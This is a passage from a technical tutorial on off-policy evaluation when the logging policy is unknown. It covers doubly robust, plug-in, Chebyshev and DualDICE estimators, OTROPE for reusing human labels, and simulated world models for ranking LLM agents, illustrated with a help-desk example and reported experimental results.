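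$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\hat\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\bigl(r_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\right].$$

Its name refers to the fact that it needs only one of the two models to be right. To see why, treat both models as fixed and take the average over the old policy's choices on an input $x$. The residual for action $a$ is $v(x,a) - \hat r(x,a)$ on average, and it enters with probability $\mu(a \mid x)$ and weight $\pi(a \mid x)/\hat\mu(a \mid x)$. Subtracting the true value, $\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,v(x,a)$, leaves the bias:

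$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid x)}{\hat\mu(a \mid x)} - 1\right)\bigl(v(x,a) - \hat r(x,a)\bigr).$$

Each term in the bias is the relative error in the probability multiplied by the error in the predicted outcome, so it is zero if either error is zero. If both errors are small, their product is smaller still. For example, a 10% error in the probabilities and a 10-point error in the predicted outcomes produce a bias of about one point.

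The help desk example shows all four cases for the policy "always short", whose true success rate is 55%. The wrong outcome model uses only reply length, and the wrong estimate of the old policy gives every reply a probability of 0.5.

| Outcome model | Choice probabilities | Outcome model's estimate | Correction from residuals | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55% | 0 | 55% |
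| Wrong | Right | 70% | −15 points | 55% |
| Right | Wrong | 55% | 0 | 55% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 70% | 0 | 70% |

In the second row, the outcome model predicts 70% for every short reply. This is 10 points too low for the 400 easy questions, which have weight 1.25, and 40 points too high for the 100 hard ones, which have weight 5. The correction is (400 × 0.1 × 1.25 − 100 × 0.4 × 5)/1,000 = −0.15. The last row also shows the result when the log doesn't record question difficulty, because the omission makes both models wrong.

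The estimator also explains the puzzle of the fair coin. Zhou and colleagues show that weighting with observed frequencies is algebraically the same as a doubly robust estimate whose outcome model is the table of average results. Estimating the probabilities therefore adds an outcome model implicitly. If the analyst already uses a correct outcome model, this brings no further gain, and estimated and true probabilities give the same variance in large samples.

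Under plain weighting, fitting the old policy on a separate sample loses the advantage of estimating the choice probabilities. A doubly robust estimate already gets that advantage from its outcome model, so the analyst can use *cross-fitting* to guard against overfitting. This means fitting both models on part of the log, applying them to the rest, then swapping the parts and averaging the results.

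In the sepsis study, Raghu and colleagues also tried doubly robust estimates on samples of 200 patients, and these were not the best choice in either of two tests. For the random division, the outcome model alone had a mean squared error of about 0.18, and adding the weighted residuals raised it to about 2. When one group had never received vasopressors, the error was 3.87 for the outcome model and 3.90 for the doubly robust estimate, compared with 2.04 for plain weighting with nearest neighbours. The doubly robust guarantee applies to large samples and requires one model to be correct, but here the samples were small and both models were approximations.

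Most doubly robust methods assume that the analyst knows the old policy, and some fit the outcome model to minimise the variance of the final estimate. When the old policy's choice probabilities are themselves estimates, that calculation is inaccurate, because estimating them changes the variance. *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (Lee and Paik, 2024) presents a method, DRUnknown, that accounts for this change. It first fits the old policy by maximum likelihood, then fits the outcome model together with an extra term that represents the effect of having estimated the old policy. This term helps to find the best outcome model and then drops out of the final formula.

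If the model of the old policy is correct, DRUnknown has the lowest asymptotic variance of any doubly robust estimator that uses the same estimated probabilities. If the outcome model is also correct, that variance reaches the theoretical minimum for the problem. Lee and Paik used plain weighting by the true probabilities as a baseline. On 10,000 simulated records, weighting with estimated probabilities had 76% of the baseline's mean squared error, an earlier variance-minimising doubly robust method had 74%, and DRUnknown had 68%. On six datasets adapted from classification problems, DRUnknown was always the most accurate, though its lead was sometimes less than 1% of the baseline's error.

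In both experiments, however, the analyst's model of the old policy had the right form. For the six datasets, its only unknown was the proportion in which the old policy mixed a known rule with random choice. The results therefore provide little evidence about cases where nobody can write down how an old ranking system or group of annotators made its choices.

### Logs from several old policies

A log often combines the choices of several model versions or annotators, without a record of who or what made each one. Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, show that this loss can be harmless. If policy $k$ produced a share $\rho_k$ of the records, the pooled log behaves much like the output of one mixed policy:

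$$\mu_*(a \mid x) = \sum_k \rho_k\,\mu_k(a \mid x).$$

Kallus and colleagues prove that the best possible estimator is a doubly robust one that uses these mixed probabilities. The lowest achievable variance is the same whether or not the analyst knows which policy made each choice. This helps when the policies are unknown, because a model fitted to the pooled log estimates the mixture directly.

If the two help-desk versions each answered 50 hard questions, giving short replies with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, an analyst who knows which version wrote each reply might give the short replies weights of 5 and 1.67. The effective sample size for evaluating "always short" is then 30. Using the pooled probability of 0.4 instead gives all 40 short replies a weight of 2.5 and raises the effective sample size to 40. Pooling also relaxes the overlap condition, because only one of the policies needs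 to have sometimes tried an action.

Old systems that never randomised can be usable for the same reason. Strehl and colleagues treat a sequence of deterministic policies $h_1, \dots, h_T$ as a single random one, whose probability of an action is the share of the policies that would have chosen it:

$$\mu(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[h_t(x) = a].$$

Suppose one version of an advertising system always showed ad A on a certain page, and its successor always showed ad B. If the first ran for six days and the second for four, a visitor who was equally likely to arrive on any of the ten days had a 0.6 probability of seeing A, even though neither version chose ads at random.

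This assumes that the inputs and their results are unrelated to which version was running. If the successor went live just before Christmas, when people click on more ads anyway, ad B will look better than it is. The analyst can add the date to the inputs, but then each action has to appear in each period, and with a deterministic system it may not. Similarly, pooling annotators is safe if examples were assigned to them at random, but not if the most experienced annotators got the difficult cases and the log does not show which cases those were.

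### Small probabilities

Maximum likelihood puts too small a penalty on the errors that matter most for weighting. Estimating a true probability of 0.01 as 0.005 reduces the expected log-likelihood by about the same amount as estimating 0.5 as 0.47. But the first mistake doubles a weight of 100, while the second raises a weight of 2 by 6%. *Regularized calibrated estimation of propensity scores with model misspecification and high-dimensional data* (2017) makes the general point that fitting by likelihood does not directly control the relative error of the probabilities. These relative errors also harm doubly robust estimates, even when the model of the old policy is nearly right.

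Small estimates also tend to be the least reliable, because they usually come from rarely chosen actions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Instance Reweighting for Off-Policy Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) confirmed this on KuaiRec, a public recommendation dataset, where the items with the fewest records had both the lowest estimated probabilities and the widest confidence intervals. A common precaution is to cap the weights, but a cap treats a large weight that the data support well the same as one that is probably a mistake.

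Zhang and colleagues instead multiply each weight by a factor $\phi$ that depends on how uncertain the probability is. Ideally, $\phi$ would minimise

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid x)}{\hat\mu(a \mid x)}\,\phi - 1\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\hat\mu(a \mid x)}\,\phi\right)^2 ,$$

where the left-hand term penalises bias, the other penalises variance, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance. The true $\mu$ is unknown, so the method computes a confidence interval for it and picks the $\phi$ that does best in the worst case within that interval. Large weights shrink more the more uncertain they are. Moderate weights can grow with uncertainty, which stops the method from neglecting rare actions that worked well.

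They used the weights to train recommendation policies on three versions of a synthetic dataset. The table gives the share of each policy's top five recommendations that were correct.

| Training method | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for the old policy | 55.5% | 55.1% | 53.9% |
| Estimated probabilities, capped weights | 55.2% | 55.3% | 54.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour calibration | 55.8% | 55.3% | 54.1% |
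| Uncertainty-aware weights | 56.1% | 55.7% | 54.3% |
| True probabilities | 55.9% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The uncertainty-aware weights did better than every other method that lacked the true probabilities, and better than using the true probabilities in two of the three versions. The margins were small, with a gain of about half a percentage point over no correction. Capped weights did worse than no correction in the first version. Zhang and colleagues also report improvements on three real recommendation datasets. Some loss is unavoidable for any method when the old policy is unknown and the log has few records of each action.

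### Long sequences

The errors become far worse when the old policy made a sequence of choices, such as the tokens of a reply or the daily treatments of a patient. The weight of a sequence is the product of one ratio per step, so the errors multiply. If the true probability of each token is 1% higher than the estimate, the weight is $1.01^{40} \approx 1.5$ times too large for a 40-token reply and $1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$ times too large for a 1,000-token reply.

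Liu, Raghu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, turn this into a bound. Suppose no estimated probability is off by more than a fraction $\delta$, the results are never negative, and the analyst fitted the old policy on separate data. Then for sequences of $H$ steps and a target policy with true value $V$,

$$|\text{bias}| \le \bigl[(1-\delta)^{-H} - 1\bigr]\,V .$$

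They also give an example that reaches the exponential rate. An old policy turns left or right at random at each of $H$ forks. The path that always turns left earns a reward of 1, and every other path earns 0. The target policy always turns left, so its value is 1. If the analyst underestimates the probability of each left turn on that path by a fraction $\delta$, the expected estimate is $(1-\delta)^{-H}$. With 15 forks and 5% errors, the expected estimate is 2.16.

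This is a worst case because all the errors are in the same direction. If each token's error were 1% up or down at random, the errors would largely cancel, and the weight of a 1,000-token reply would typically be off by a factor of about 1.4. But many real errors are systematic. A wrong temperature or system prompt shifts the probabilities of a large share of the tokens in a related way. Developers who guess a teacher model's probabilities in training run the same risk. Raghu and colleagues found that an average error of 0.06 in the probabilities could change the estimated value by more than 50% in a simulated navigation task with only 15 steps.

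Even with a correct model of the old policy, estimates can be biased in small samples. Zhou and colleagues show that their bound on the error from this bias grows exponentially with the number of steps, unless the target and old policies are the same. Conditioning on more of the earlier steps reduces variance in large samples but adds to this bias. In a five-step test by Hanna and colleagues, estimated probabilities that depended on three or four earlier steps gave worse results than the true probabilities until the log was large. Zhou and colleagues found the same trade-off in 2025 in a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart.

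The product of estimated token probabilities is rarely a usable denominator for long replies. Grouping whole replies into a few broad actions, such as short and long, replaces many small token-level errors with a single error that can be checked against frequencies in the log.

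## Estimating results without choice probabilities

An analyst who lacks the choice probabilities can also leave them out. The simplest way is the *plug-in estimator*, which averages the logged results of each action and then weights those averages by how often the target policy takes each action. For a single kind of input, it is

$$\hat V_{\text{plug}}(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat r(a),$$

where $\hat r(a)$ is the average result in the records with action $a$. With several kinds of input, the analyst needs separate averages for each, like those in the help-desk table. The answer is then the same as from importance weighting with observed frequencies.

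The plug-in estimate does poorly when an action happens to be missing from the log. An action that the old policy takes 1% of the time is absent from $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of logs with 100 records. It then has no results to average and is usually scored as zero. If the action succeeds 80% of the time and the target policy always takes it, the plug-in estimate averages only 51% over many such logs.

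For a log of $n$ records, if $v(a)$ is the expected result of action $a$, the average error is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{plug}}] - V = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,v(a)\,\bigl(1-\mu(a)\bigr)^n .$$

If results are never negative, all the terms have the same sign, so errors on different actions add up instead of cancelling. Scoring a missing action at the overall average would help if that action resembled the others, but the old policy may have avoided it because it was worse.

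### What an unknown old policy costs

*Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) works out how much accuracy an analyst loses by not knowing the old policy. It considers one kind of input, $k$ possible actions, and results between zero and a known maximum. It compares the analyst with an "oracle", an imaginary analyst who has the same log and also knows every choice probability.

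They divide an estimator's mean squared error by the smallest worst-case error that the oracle could guarantee with the same old policy. Worst-case error alone would make every method look equally bad, because for any target policy, some old policy hardly ever takes the same actions. In that case, even always answering zero is about as good as any other method.

The oracle's best method, up to a constant factor, is the *Switch estimator*. It uses importance weighting for actions with moderate weights and plug-in averages for actions with very large weights. If results lie between 0 and 1, the actions with moderate weights contribute about $\sum_a \pi(a)^2/(n\mu(a))$ to the squared error.

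The plug-in estimator's squared error can be larger than the oracle's by a factor proportional to $s$, the number of actions the target policy uses. The extra error comes from the missing actions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\left(\sum_a \pi(a)\,(1-\mu(a))^n\right)^2 \le s\sum_a \pi(a)^2\,(1-\mu(a))^{2n} \le s\sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{n\,\mu(a)} .$$

The right-hand side is $s$ times the oracle's error for the moderate group. The factor $s$ arises because the plug-in errors all have the same sign, while the random errors of importance weighting largely cancel across actions. Actions with very large weights need no extra factor because the oracle's error is also large for them.

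A better estimator can't avoid most of this loss. Ma, Zhu and colleagues prove that if the log is long enough and the target policy chooses evenly among $s$ actions, any method that lacks the choice probabilities can do worse than the oracle by a factor of about $s/\log k$. The plug-in estimator is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best such method.

An example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose the help desk has 1,000 stock replies, and the target policy picks each equally often. In one scenario, every reply works half the time and the old policy also picked evenly, so both policies have a 50% success rate. In another, 100 replies always work and 900 never do, but the old policy chose from the 100 good ones half the time. Its success rate is still 50%, but the target policy's is 10%.

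A log of 20 records will usually look the same in both scenarios, with 20 different replies, about half of them successful. With the choice probabilities, importance weighting gives about 50% in one scenario (standard error 11 points) and 10% in the other (standard error 2 points). Without them, an analyst can do little better than answer 30%, which is off by 20 points in both scenarios. The plug-in estimate is about 1%, because it counts the roughly 980 unseen replies as failures. The theorem ignores constant factors, so a "nearly optimal" estimate can still be very inaccurate.

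In a longer log, the good replies would start to repeat in the second scenario, which would reveal that the old policy favoured them.

### Why the loss disappears in large logs

These results are consistent with the finding by Hanna and colleagues that, in large samples, estimated probabilities do at least as well as true ones. Their finding assumes that the old policy and the set of actions stay fixed as the log grows. An action with a 1% probability is then missing from 37% of logs with 100 records, 0.7% of logs with 500, and 0.004% of logs with 1,000. The error from missing actions soon becomes negligible compared with ordinary sampling error, and knowing the old policy brings no further gain. The comparison with the oracle instead allows a different worst-case old policy for each log size, with rarer actions in longer logs.

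Whether a real log counts as large depends on its number of records per action. In one simulation, Ma, Zhu and colleagues increased the numbers of actions and records together, keeping 1.5 records per action. With 1,000 actions and 1,500 records, about 24% of the actions are missing from the log on average, and the plug-in estimate of a true 50% success rate is about 12 points too low. That error hardly shrinks as both numbers grow, whereas the squared error of the Switch estimator, which uses the true probabilities, falls in proportion to $1/n$.

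Nearly every text logged from a language model may be unique. If so, the analyst can't reach the large-sample case by collecting more data unless they also group the replies into a few broad types.

### Knowing only the smallest choice probability

An analyst may know a little about the old policy, such as a design rule that an advertising system had to show every eligible ad at least once in 5,000 page views. Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest probability that the old policy gives any action. For results between 0 and 1, the plug-in estimator's squared error is at most a constant times

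$$e^{-2n p_{\min}} + \text{the oracle's squared error}.$$

If $p_{\min}$ is at least $(\log k)/n$, the plug-in estimator matches the oracle up to a constant factor. With 500 actions, this requires the rarest action to appear at least about six times on average. In a log of 10,000 records, its probability would have to be at least about 0.06%.

When $p_{\min}$ is somewhat lower, a better estimator can use its value. This estimator uses actions that appear only a few times to make up for those that don't appear at all. Suppose every action has an expected count between 0.5 and 1.5. The simplest version doubles the result of every action that appears exactly once. An action with an expected count of 1 is absent about 37% of the time, appears once 37% of the time, and appears more often 26% of the time. With doubling, its average contribution is $2 \times 0.37 + 0.26 = 1$ times the correct amount,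 so the bias disappears. At expected counts of 0.5 and 1.5, doubling halves the bias.

The full method sets a multiplier for each small count, using a Chebyshev polynomial to keep the bias low across all possible probabilities. The penalty for missing actions then falls to about $e^{-c\sqrt{n p_{\min} \log k}}$ for some constant $c$. But if $p_{\min}$ is below roughly $1/(n \log k)$, no method can guarantee a useful estimate. The method's guarantee also requires the target policy to spread its choices over many actions. Ma, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that having to know $p_{\min}$ makes the method less practical.

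One experiment used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset to estimate the average rating of 500 films, weighting each film equally. The estimates came from random samples of ratings in which popular films dominated. The Chebyshev estimator, which was given only the smallest probability, was more accurate than the plug-in estimator, especially on small samples. The Switch estimator, which was given all the probabilities, was the most accurate at every sample size.

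### DualDICE

Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, take another route. They learn the importance weight as a single quantity, without estimating its denominator. Their method is for sequences of choices, such as a support conversation with several turns. The *state* $s$ is the input at a given step, and it may depend on earlier actions. The *visit frequency* of a state and action under the target policy is

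$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Let $d^D(s,a)$ be the frequency of the same pair in the data. If the analyst knew the ratio $w = d^\pi/d^D$, the average of $w(s,a)\,r$ over the log would estimate the target policy's discounted result per step.

The derivation starts from a fact about parabolas. For any positive $m$, the expression $\tfrac12 m x^2 - qx$ is lowest at $x = q/m$. Setting $m = d^D(s,a)$ and $q = d^\pi(s,a)$ for every pair and adding up gives

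$$J_1(x) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\bigl[x(s,a)^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\bigl[x(s,a)\bigr].$$

The function $x$ that minimises this is the ratio $w$. The analyst can compute the left-hand average from the log, but the right-hand average requires data from the target policy, which nobody has run.

A change of variables removes this obstacle. Define a new function $\nu$ by

$$\nu(s,a) = x(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nu(s',a')\bigr],$$

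where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the target policy's action there. So $\nu$ is the discounted total of $x$ that the target policy would collect from that point on. Substituting for $x$ in the troublesome average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[x] = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nu(s_t,a_t) - \gamma\,\nu(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nu(s_0,a_0)\bigr].$$

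Every term after the initial one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the starting step remains. The objective becomes

$$J(\nu) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\Bigl[\bigl(\nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]\bigr)^2\Bigr] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nu(s_0,a_0)\bigr].$$

The objective $J$ does not contain the old policy's choice probabilities. The analyst takes each state, action and next state from the log, and can sample $a'$ and $a_0$ from the target policy. The old policy affects $J$ only through how often each state-action pair occurs in the log. After minimising $J$, the analyst recovers the ratio as $w(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]$.

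One practical difficulty remains. The expectation inside the square is an average over possible next states, but the log usually holds only one next state per record, and squaring a single noisy value gives too large an answer on average. Nachum and colleagues use the identity $\tfrac12 y^2 = \max_\zeta\,(y\zeta - \tfrac12\zeta^2)$ to remove the square:

$$\min_\nu \max_\zeta\; \mathbb{E}_{d^D}\Bigl[\bigl(\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\nu(s',a')\bigr)\zeta(s,a) - \tfrac12\zeta(s,a)^2\Bigr] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nu(s_0,a_0)\bigr].$$

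A single record now gives an unbiased estimate of the objective, and at the solution $\zeta$ equals the ratio $w$. In practice, $\nu$ and $\zeta$ can be two neural networks trained against each other.

### Overlap in a one-step problem

With $\gamma = 0$, only the first step counts and $\nu$ equals $x$. If each input $s$ is as frequent in the log as it is in general, $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the frequency of $s$ times $\pi(a \mid s)$, and $d^D(s,a)$ is the same frequency times $\mu(a \mid s)$. The ratio $d^\pi(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$ is then $\pi(a \mid s)/\mu(a \mid s)$, the ordinary importance weight.

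On the help desk, short replies to hard questions make up 10% of the log but would make up 50% under "always short". The objective for that pair is $\tfrac12(0.1)x^2 - 0.5x$, which is lowest at $x = 5$, the same weight as before.

If the old model had never given hard questions a short reply, the objective would be just $-0.5x$, which has no minimum. DualDICE therefore still needs overlap, which Nachum and colleagues assume explicitly. A neural network would still return a finite number for a hard question paired with a short reply, but that number would depend on the network's limits and how it extrapolates.

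Hidden information biases DualDICE too. Without the "easy" and "hard" labels, it gives the same 70% for "always short" as the other methods. If the analyst fits a separate value for each kind of input and action, the one-step method gives exactly the plug-in estimate. It is still subject to the extra error that Ma, Zhu and colleagues derived for an unknown old policy.

The advantage comes with longer sequences. Suppose a conversation has 15 turns, and each brings a new question that is equally likely to be easy or hard, whatever happened earlier. If all the questions are hard and all the replies short, the importance weight for the whole conversation under "always short" is $5^{15}$, or about 30 billion. The ratio of visit frequencies is never more than 5, because it compares only how often each situation arises.

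This works because many histories lead to the same state. It doesn't help with the tokens of a single reply if the state is the entire text so far. Each state then has only one history, and the ratio of visit frequencies is again the product of all the token ratios up to that point.

Nachum and colleagues compared DualDICE with an earlier method that also learns ratios of visit frequencies but needs the old policy's probability of choosing each recorded action. On Taxi, a simulated driving task small enough to solve exactly, the two were about equally accurate. On Cartpole (balancing a pole) and Reacher (moving a robot arm), where both methods needed neural networks, DualDICE gave stable and fairly accurate estimates. The earlier method did poorly, and did even worse when it had to estimate the old policy. On Reacher, its training was so unstable that it learned nothing. All these tests used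 simulators, and Nachum and colleagues left real-world data to future work.

*Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposes a compromise for logs from several unknown policies. The method fits one mixed policy $\hat\mu$ to the pooled choices, then learns a ratio $\omega(s)$ over states alone. Each record gets the weight $\omega(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)/\hat\mu(a \mid s)$. This ratio is a simpler function than DualDICE's, which depends on both state and action. The paper also proves that, in large samples, the learned ratio is at least as accurate with the fitted mixed policy as with the true one. It reports better accuracy than existing methods on four simulated tasks. The method is attractive if the pooled choices are easy to predict, but unlike DualDICE, it risks errors from a badly fitted policy.

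### Weighting by the result alone

The paper *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023) reduces the ratio still further. It weights each record by how much more common its result would be under the target policy:

$$w(r) = \frac{p_\pi(r)}{p_\mu(r)} = \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\,\middle|\, r\right].$$

The right-hand side is the average ordinary weight of records with result $r$, so the analyst can estimate it by regressing ordinary weights on results. If reply length had no effect on success, $w(r)$ would be 1 for every record and the estimate would be the plain average. Using the ordinary weights instead would only add noise to the estimate.

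The paper proves that the new weights give a lower variance than ordinary weights if both are known exactly. That condition is hard to meet because, on the help desk, the weight of a success under "always long" is 0.65/0.60, and anyone who knew it would already have the answer. Exact weights would reduce the standard error from 4.6 points to 1.7. But if the analyst estimated the weights from a second log of 1,000 records, the standard error would still be 4.6 points, even with the true choice probabilities.

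The regression can help more when results take many values, as revenue does, because it can smooth out some of the noise. The paper shows that the variance is then lower, with little extra bias, if the regression is accurate enough. It also reports better overall accuracy than existing methods on synthetic and real data. But the regression starts from ordinary weights, so an analyst who doesn't know the old policy still has to estimate it. The method also needs overlap.

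### Reusing human labels for a new language model

A developer who wants to evaluate a new language model can usually generate as many replies from it as needed, but lacks human judgements of them because people labelled only the old model's replies. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) presents a method for this situation that needs no probabilities from either model.

Another language model acts as a judge and scores both sets of replies. On the old replies, the developer can compare its scores with the human labels and measure its errors. If $\hat g$ is the judge's score, $g$ the human label, $\tilde z_j$ a new prompt and reply, and $z_i$ an old one, the estimate is

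$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\bigl(g(z_i) - \hat g(z_i)\bigr).$$

This has the form of the doubly robust estimator, except that the weights $w_i$ come from similarity. The method represents every prompt and reply as a point in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings are close together. It then chooses weights that make the old points resemble the new ones as closely as possible, measured by the total distance needed to move one set onto the other. Because the weights are unconstrained, the basic version of the method simply matches each new reply to its nearest labelled reply and sets $w_i$ to the share of new replies matched to reply $i$.

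Suppose the judge scores the new model at 70%, but overrates short replies by 10 points and underrates long ones by 5. If the old model wrote equal numbers of each, subtracting the average error on its replies would lower the estimate to 67.5%. But if 80% of the new model's replies are long, the correct adjustment is $0.8 \times 5 - 0.2 \times 10 = 2$ points upwards, to 72%.

Xiang and colleagues also explain why ordinary weights fail here. The ratio of the two sequence probabilities is close to zero for nearly every old reply, so the correction almost vanishes in a typical sample. In a simulation with 1,000 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled examples, their method had the lowest average error at every level of difference tested between the old and new distributions. On real evaluation tasks, they report consistent improvements over the alternatives, and combinations of weak judges sometimes did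 better than a stronger judge.

The result depends on the embedding, which may put two replies that differ by one "not" close together even though one is right and the other wrong. The nearest labelled reply may also be far away, so the developer should check the distances before trusting the correction.

### Simulated trajectories for agents

When a language model works as an agent, for example by browsing a shop's website, each action changes what it sees next. The log contains only what followed the old agent's actions, so generating new replies is not enough to evaluate a new agent. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a simulator on the log and runs the new agent in it.

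The simulator compresses each observation, such as a web page, into 64 numbers. After each action, it refines random noise over 50 steps into a representation of the next observation. A component called guidance nudges each simulated observation towards ones that make the agent's later actions more likely. An adapter turns the representation into input the agent can read, and the agent chooses its next action. Other parts of the simulator predict the score and whether the episode has ended. The estimate is the average over 32 or 64 simulated episodes of up to 30 steps.

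The tests covered question answering with a search tool (HotpotQA), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), and online shopping (WebShop). The researchers created agents of varying quality by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of an agent's actions with random ones. They then ran all five versions in the real environment and compared their ranking with the simulator's. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and −1 means they are reversed.

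The simulator's correlations averaged 0.82 over six tests. Importance weighting had the old model's token probabilities but still averaged −0.61, because its weights ranged over as many as 30 orders of magnitude. Among the alternatives to the simulator, a normalised version of importance weighting had the highest average, 0.48, but Liu, Xiong and colleagues attribute its positive scores to rounding errors.

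The table covers the five tests with a single agent. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the correlation an analyst would get without a simulator by assuming that an agent with more random actions does worse.

| Agent | Real score, no random actions | Simulated | Real score, all random | Simulated | Simulator's correlation | "More random is worse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
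| HotpotQA | 16.5% | 50.8% | 6.5% | 36.4% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ScienceWorld | 14.1% | 58.9% | 1.6% | 47.8% | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld, version 1 | 15.3% | 55.4% | 0% | 54.1% | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld, version 3 | 25.0% | 79.2% | 0% | 77.8% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | 7.3% | 48.4% | 3.2% | 45.8% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The simulated scores are far too high. In ALFWorld, a fully random agent that never succeeded received an estimate of 77.8%, perhaps partly because the researchers repeated successful episodes five times in the training data, since successes were rare. The orderings are better, but the simple rule did at least as well in every row. A sixth test pooled two differently trained HotpotQA agents, with five versions of each, and gave a correlation of 0.81. This test is more relevant to a developer choosing between agents, though most of the versions still differed in their share of random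 actions.

Five versions are also very few for a rank correlation. The 95% interval for ALFWorld version 1 ran from −0.91 to 1.00. For version 3, the correlations from five separate runs were −0.50, 0.90, 1.00, −0.30 and 0.80. The 0.80 in the table comes from averaging the estimates before ranking them.

The theory behind the guidance contains an error. Liu, Xiong and colleagues multiply the probability of each logged trajectory by the target policy's action probabilities, without dividing by the old policy's, and state that a perfect simulator would then reproduce the target policy exactly. But the product still depends on how often the old policy chose each action. For example, say the old policy gives short replies to 20% of hard questions and the target policy gives them to 50%. Multiplying gives $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ for short replies and $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ for long ones. After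 rescaling, only 20% of replies are short, the same share as under the old policy.

If the missing division were restored, the guidance term would always equal 1 and have no effect, because a website's response depends on what the agent has done, not on what it is about to do. Guidance did improve the rankings in the tests (without it, the WebShop correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.30), but the theorem doesn't explain why.

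An analyst also has no good way to tell from the log whether a simulator is accurate. Liu, Xiong and colleagues found no consistent relation between the simulator's prediction errors on held-out data and the accuracy of its final estimates. When they compressed WebShop observations into 32 numbers instead of 64, the correlation became −1.00, meaning the ranking was exactly reversed. They suggest using the simulator to shortlist agents, then doing a small number of real runs with the best or most closely matched ones.

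Agent logs also need to record the command the software executed, which can differ from what the agent wrote. In one ALFWorld episode, the old agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1.", which was not permitted at that point, so the software replaced it with "go to cabinet 1". The next observation resulted from the replacement. If the log had stored only the agent's text as the action, a simulator trained on it would have learned to associate that observation with the wrong command.

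### Which method suits which log

The analyst can start by adding up the target policy's probabilities for all actions that never appear in the log. If results lie between 0 and 1 and the total is 2%, scoring those actions as zero lowers the plug-in estimate by at most 0.02. If the total is 40%, the estimate is of little use. When there are several kinds of input, the analyst should calculate a separate total for each.

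| Log | Method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Few actions, many records of each | Plug-in averages for each kind of input | Whether every action the target policy uses appears at least several times |
| Many actions, few records of each, known minimum probability | Chebyshev estimator | Whether the target policy spreads its choices widely |
| Many actions, few records of each, no known minimum | Plug-in averages for groups of actions, or an outcome model | Whether actions in a group have similar results |
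| Sequences in which many histories lead to the same state | DualDICE, or the method of Chen and colleagues if the pooled choices are easy to predict | Whether the log covers the states the target policy would reach |
| Human labels on an old model's replies, with the new model available | OTROPE | Whether new replies have close labelled neighbours |
| Agent episodes, with live runs costly or risky | Simulated trajectories, for rough ranking only | Whether a few real runs confirm the order |

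Running two of these methods on the same log can reveal a badly fitted model, but the methods can agree and still be wrong, because information missing from the log can bias both in the same way.

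## Untried actions and hidden information

The old policy may never have tried some action, or it may have chosen actions using information that the log leaves out. A better estimator cannot solve either problem, because different facts about the world would have produced the same log. Even unlimited data of the same kind could not show which of them are true. Statisticians say that the target policy's result is not *identifiable*. An analyst can still calculate the range of results that fit the log and use that range when training a policy.

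### Actions the old policy never tried

Suppose again that the old help-desk model always gave hard questions a long reply. Importance weighting treats the result of each untried action as exactly zero, and how much harm this does depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The table shows the estimates when the company scores success as 1 and failure as 0, and when it scores success as 0 and failure as −1.

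| Policy | True success rate | Estimate, scored 1 or 0 | Estimate, scored 0 or −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 65% | 0.65 | −0.35 |
| Always short | 55% | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Short if easy, long if hard | 60% | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Long if easy, short if hard | 60% | 0.45 | −0.05 |

On the 1-or-0 scale, training produces the correct policy, "always long". On the other scale, zero is the best possible score, so every untried action looks perfect, and training produces "long if easy, short if hard", with an estimate equivalent to 95% success.

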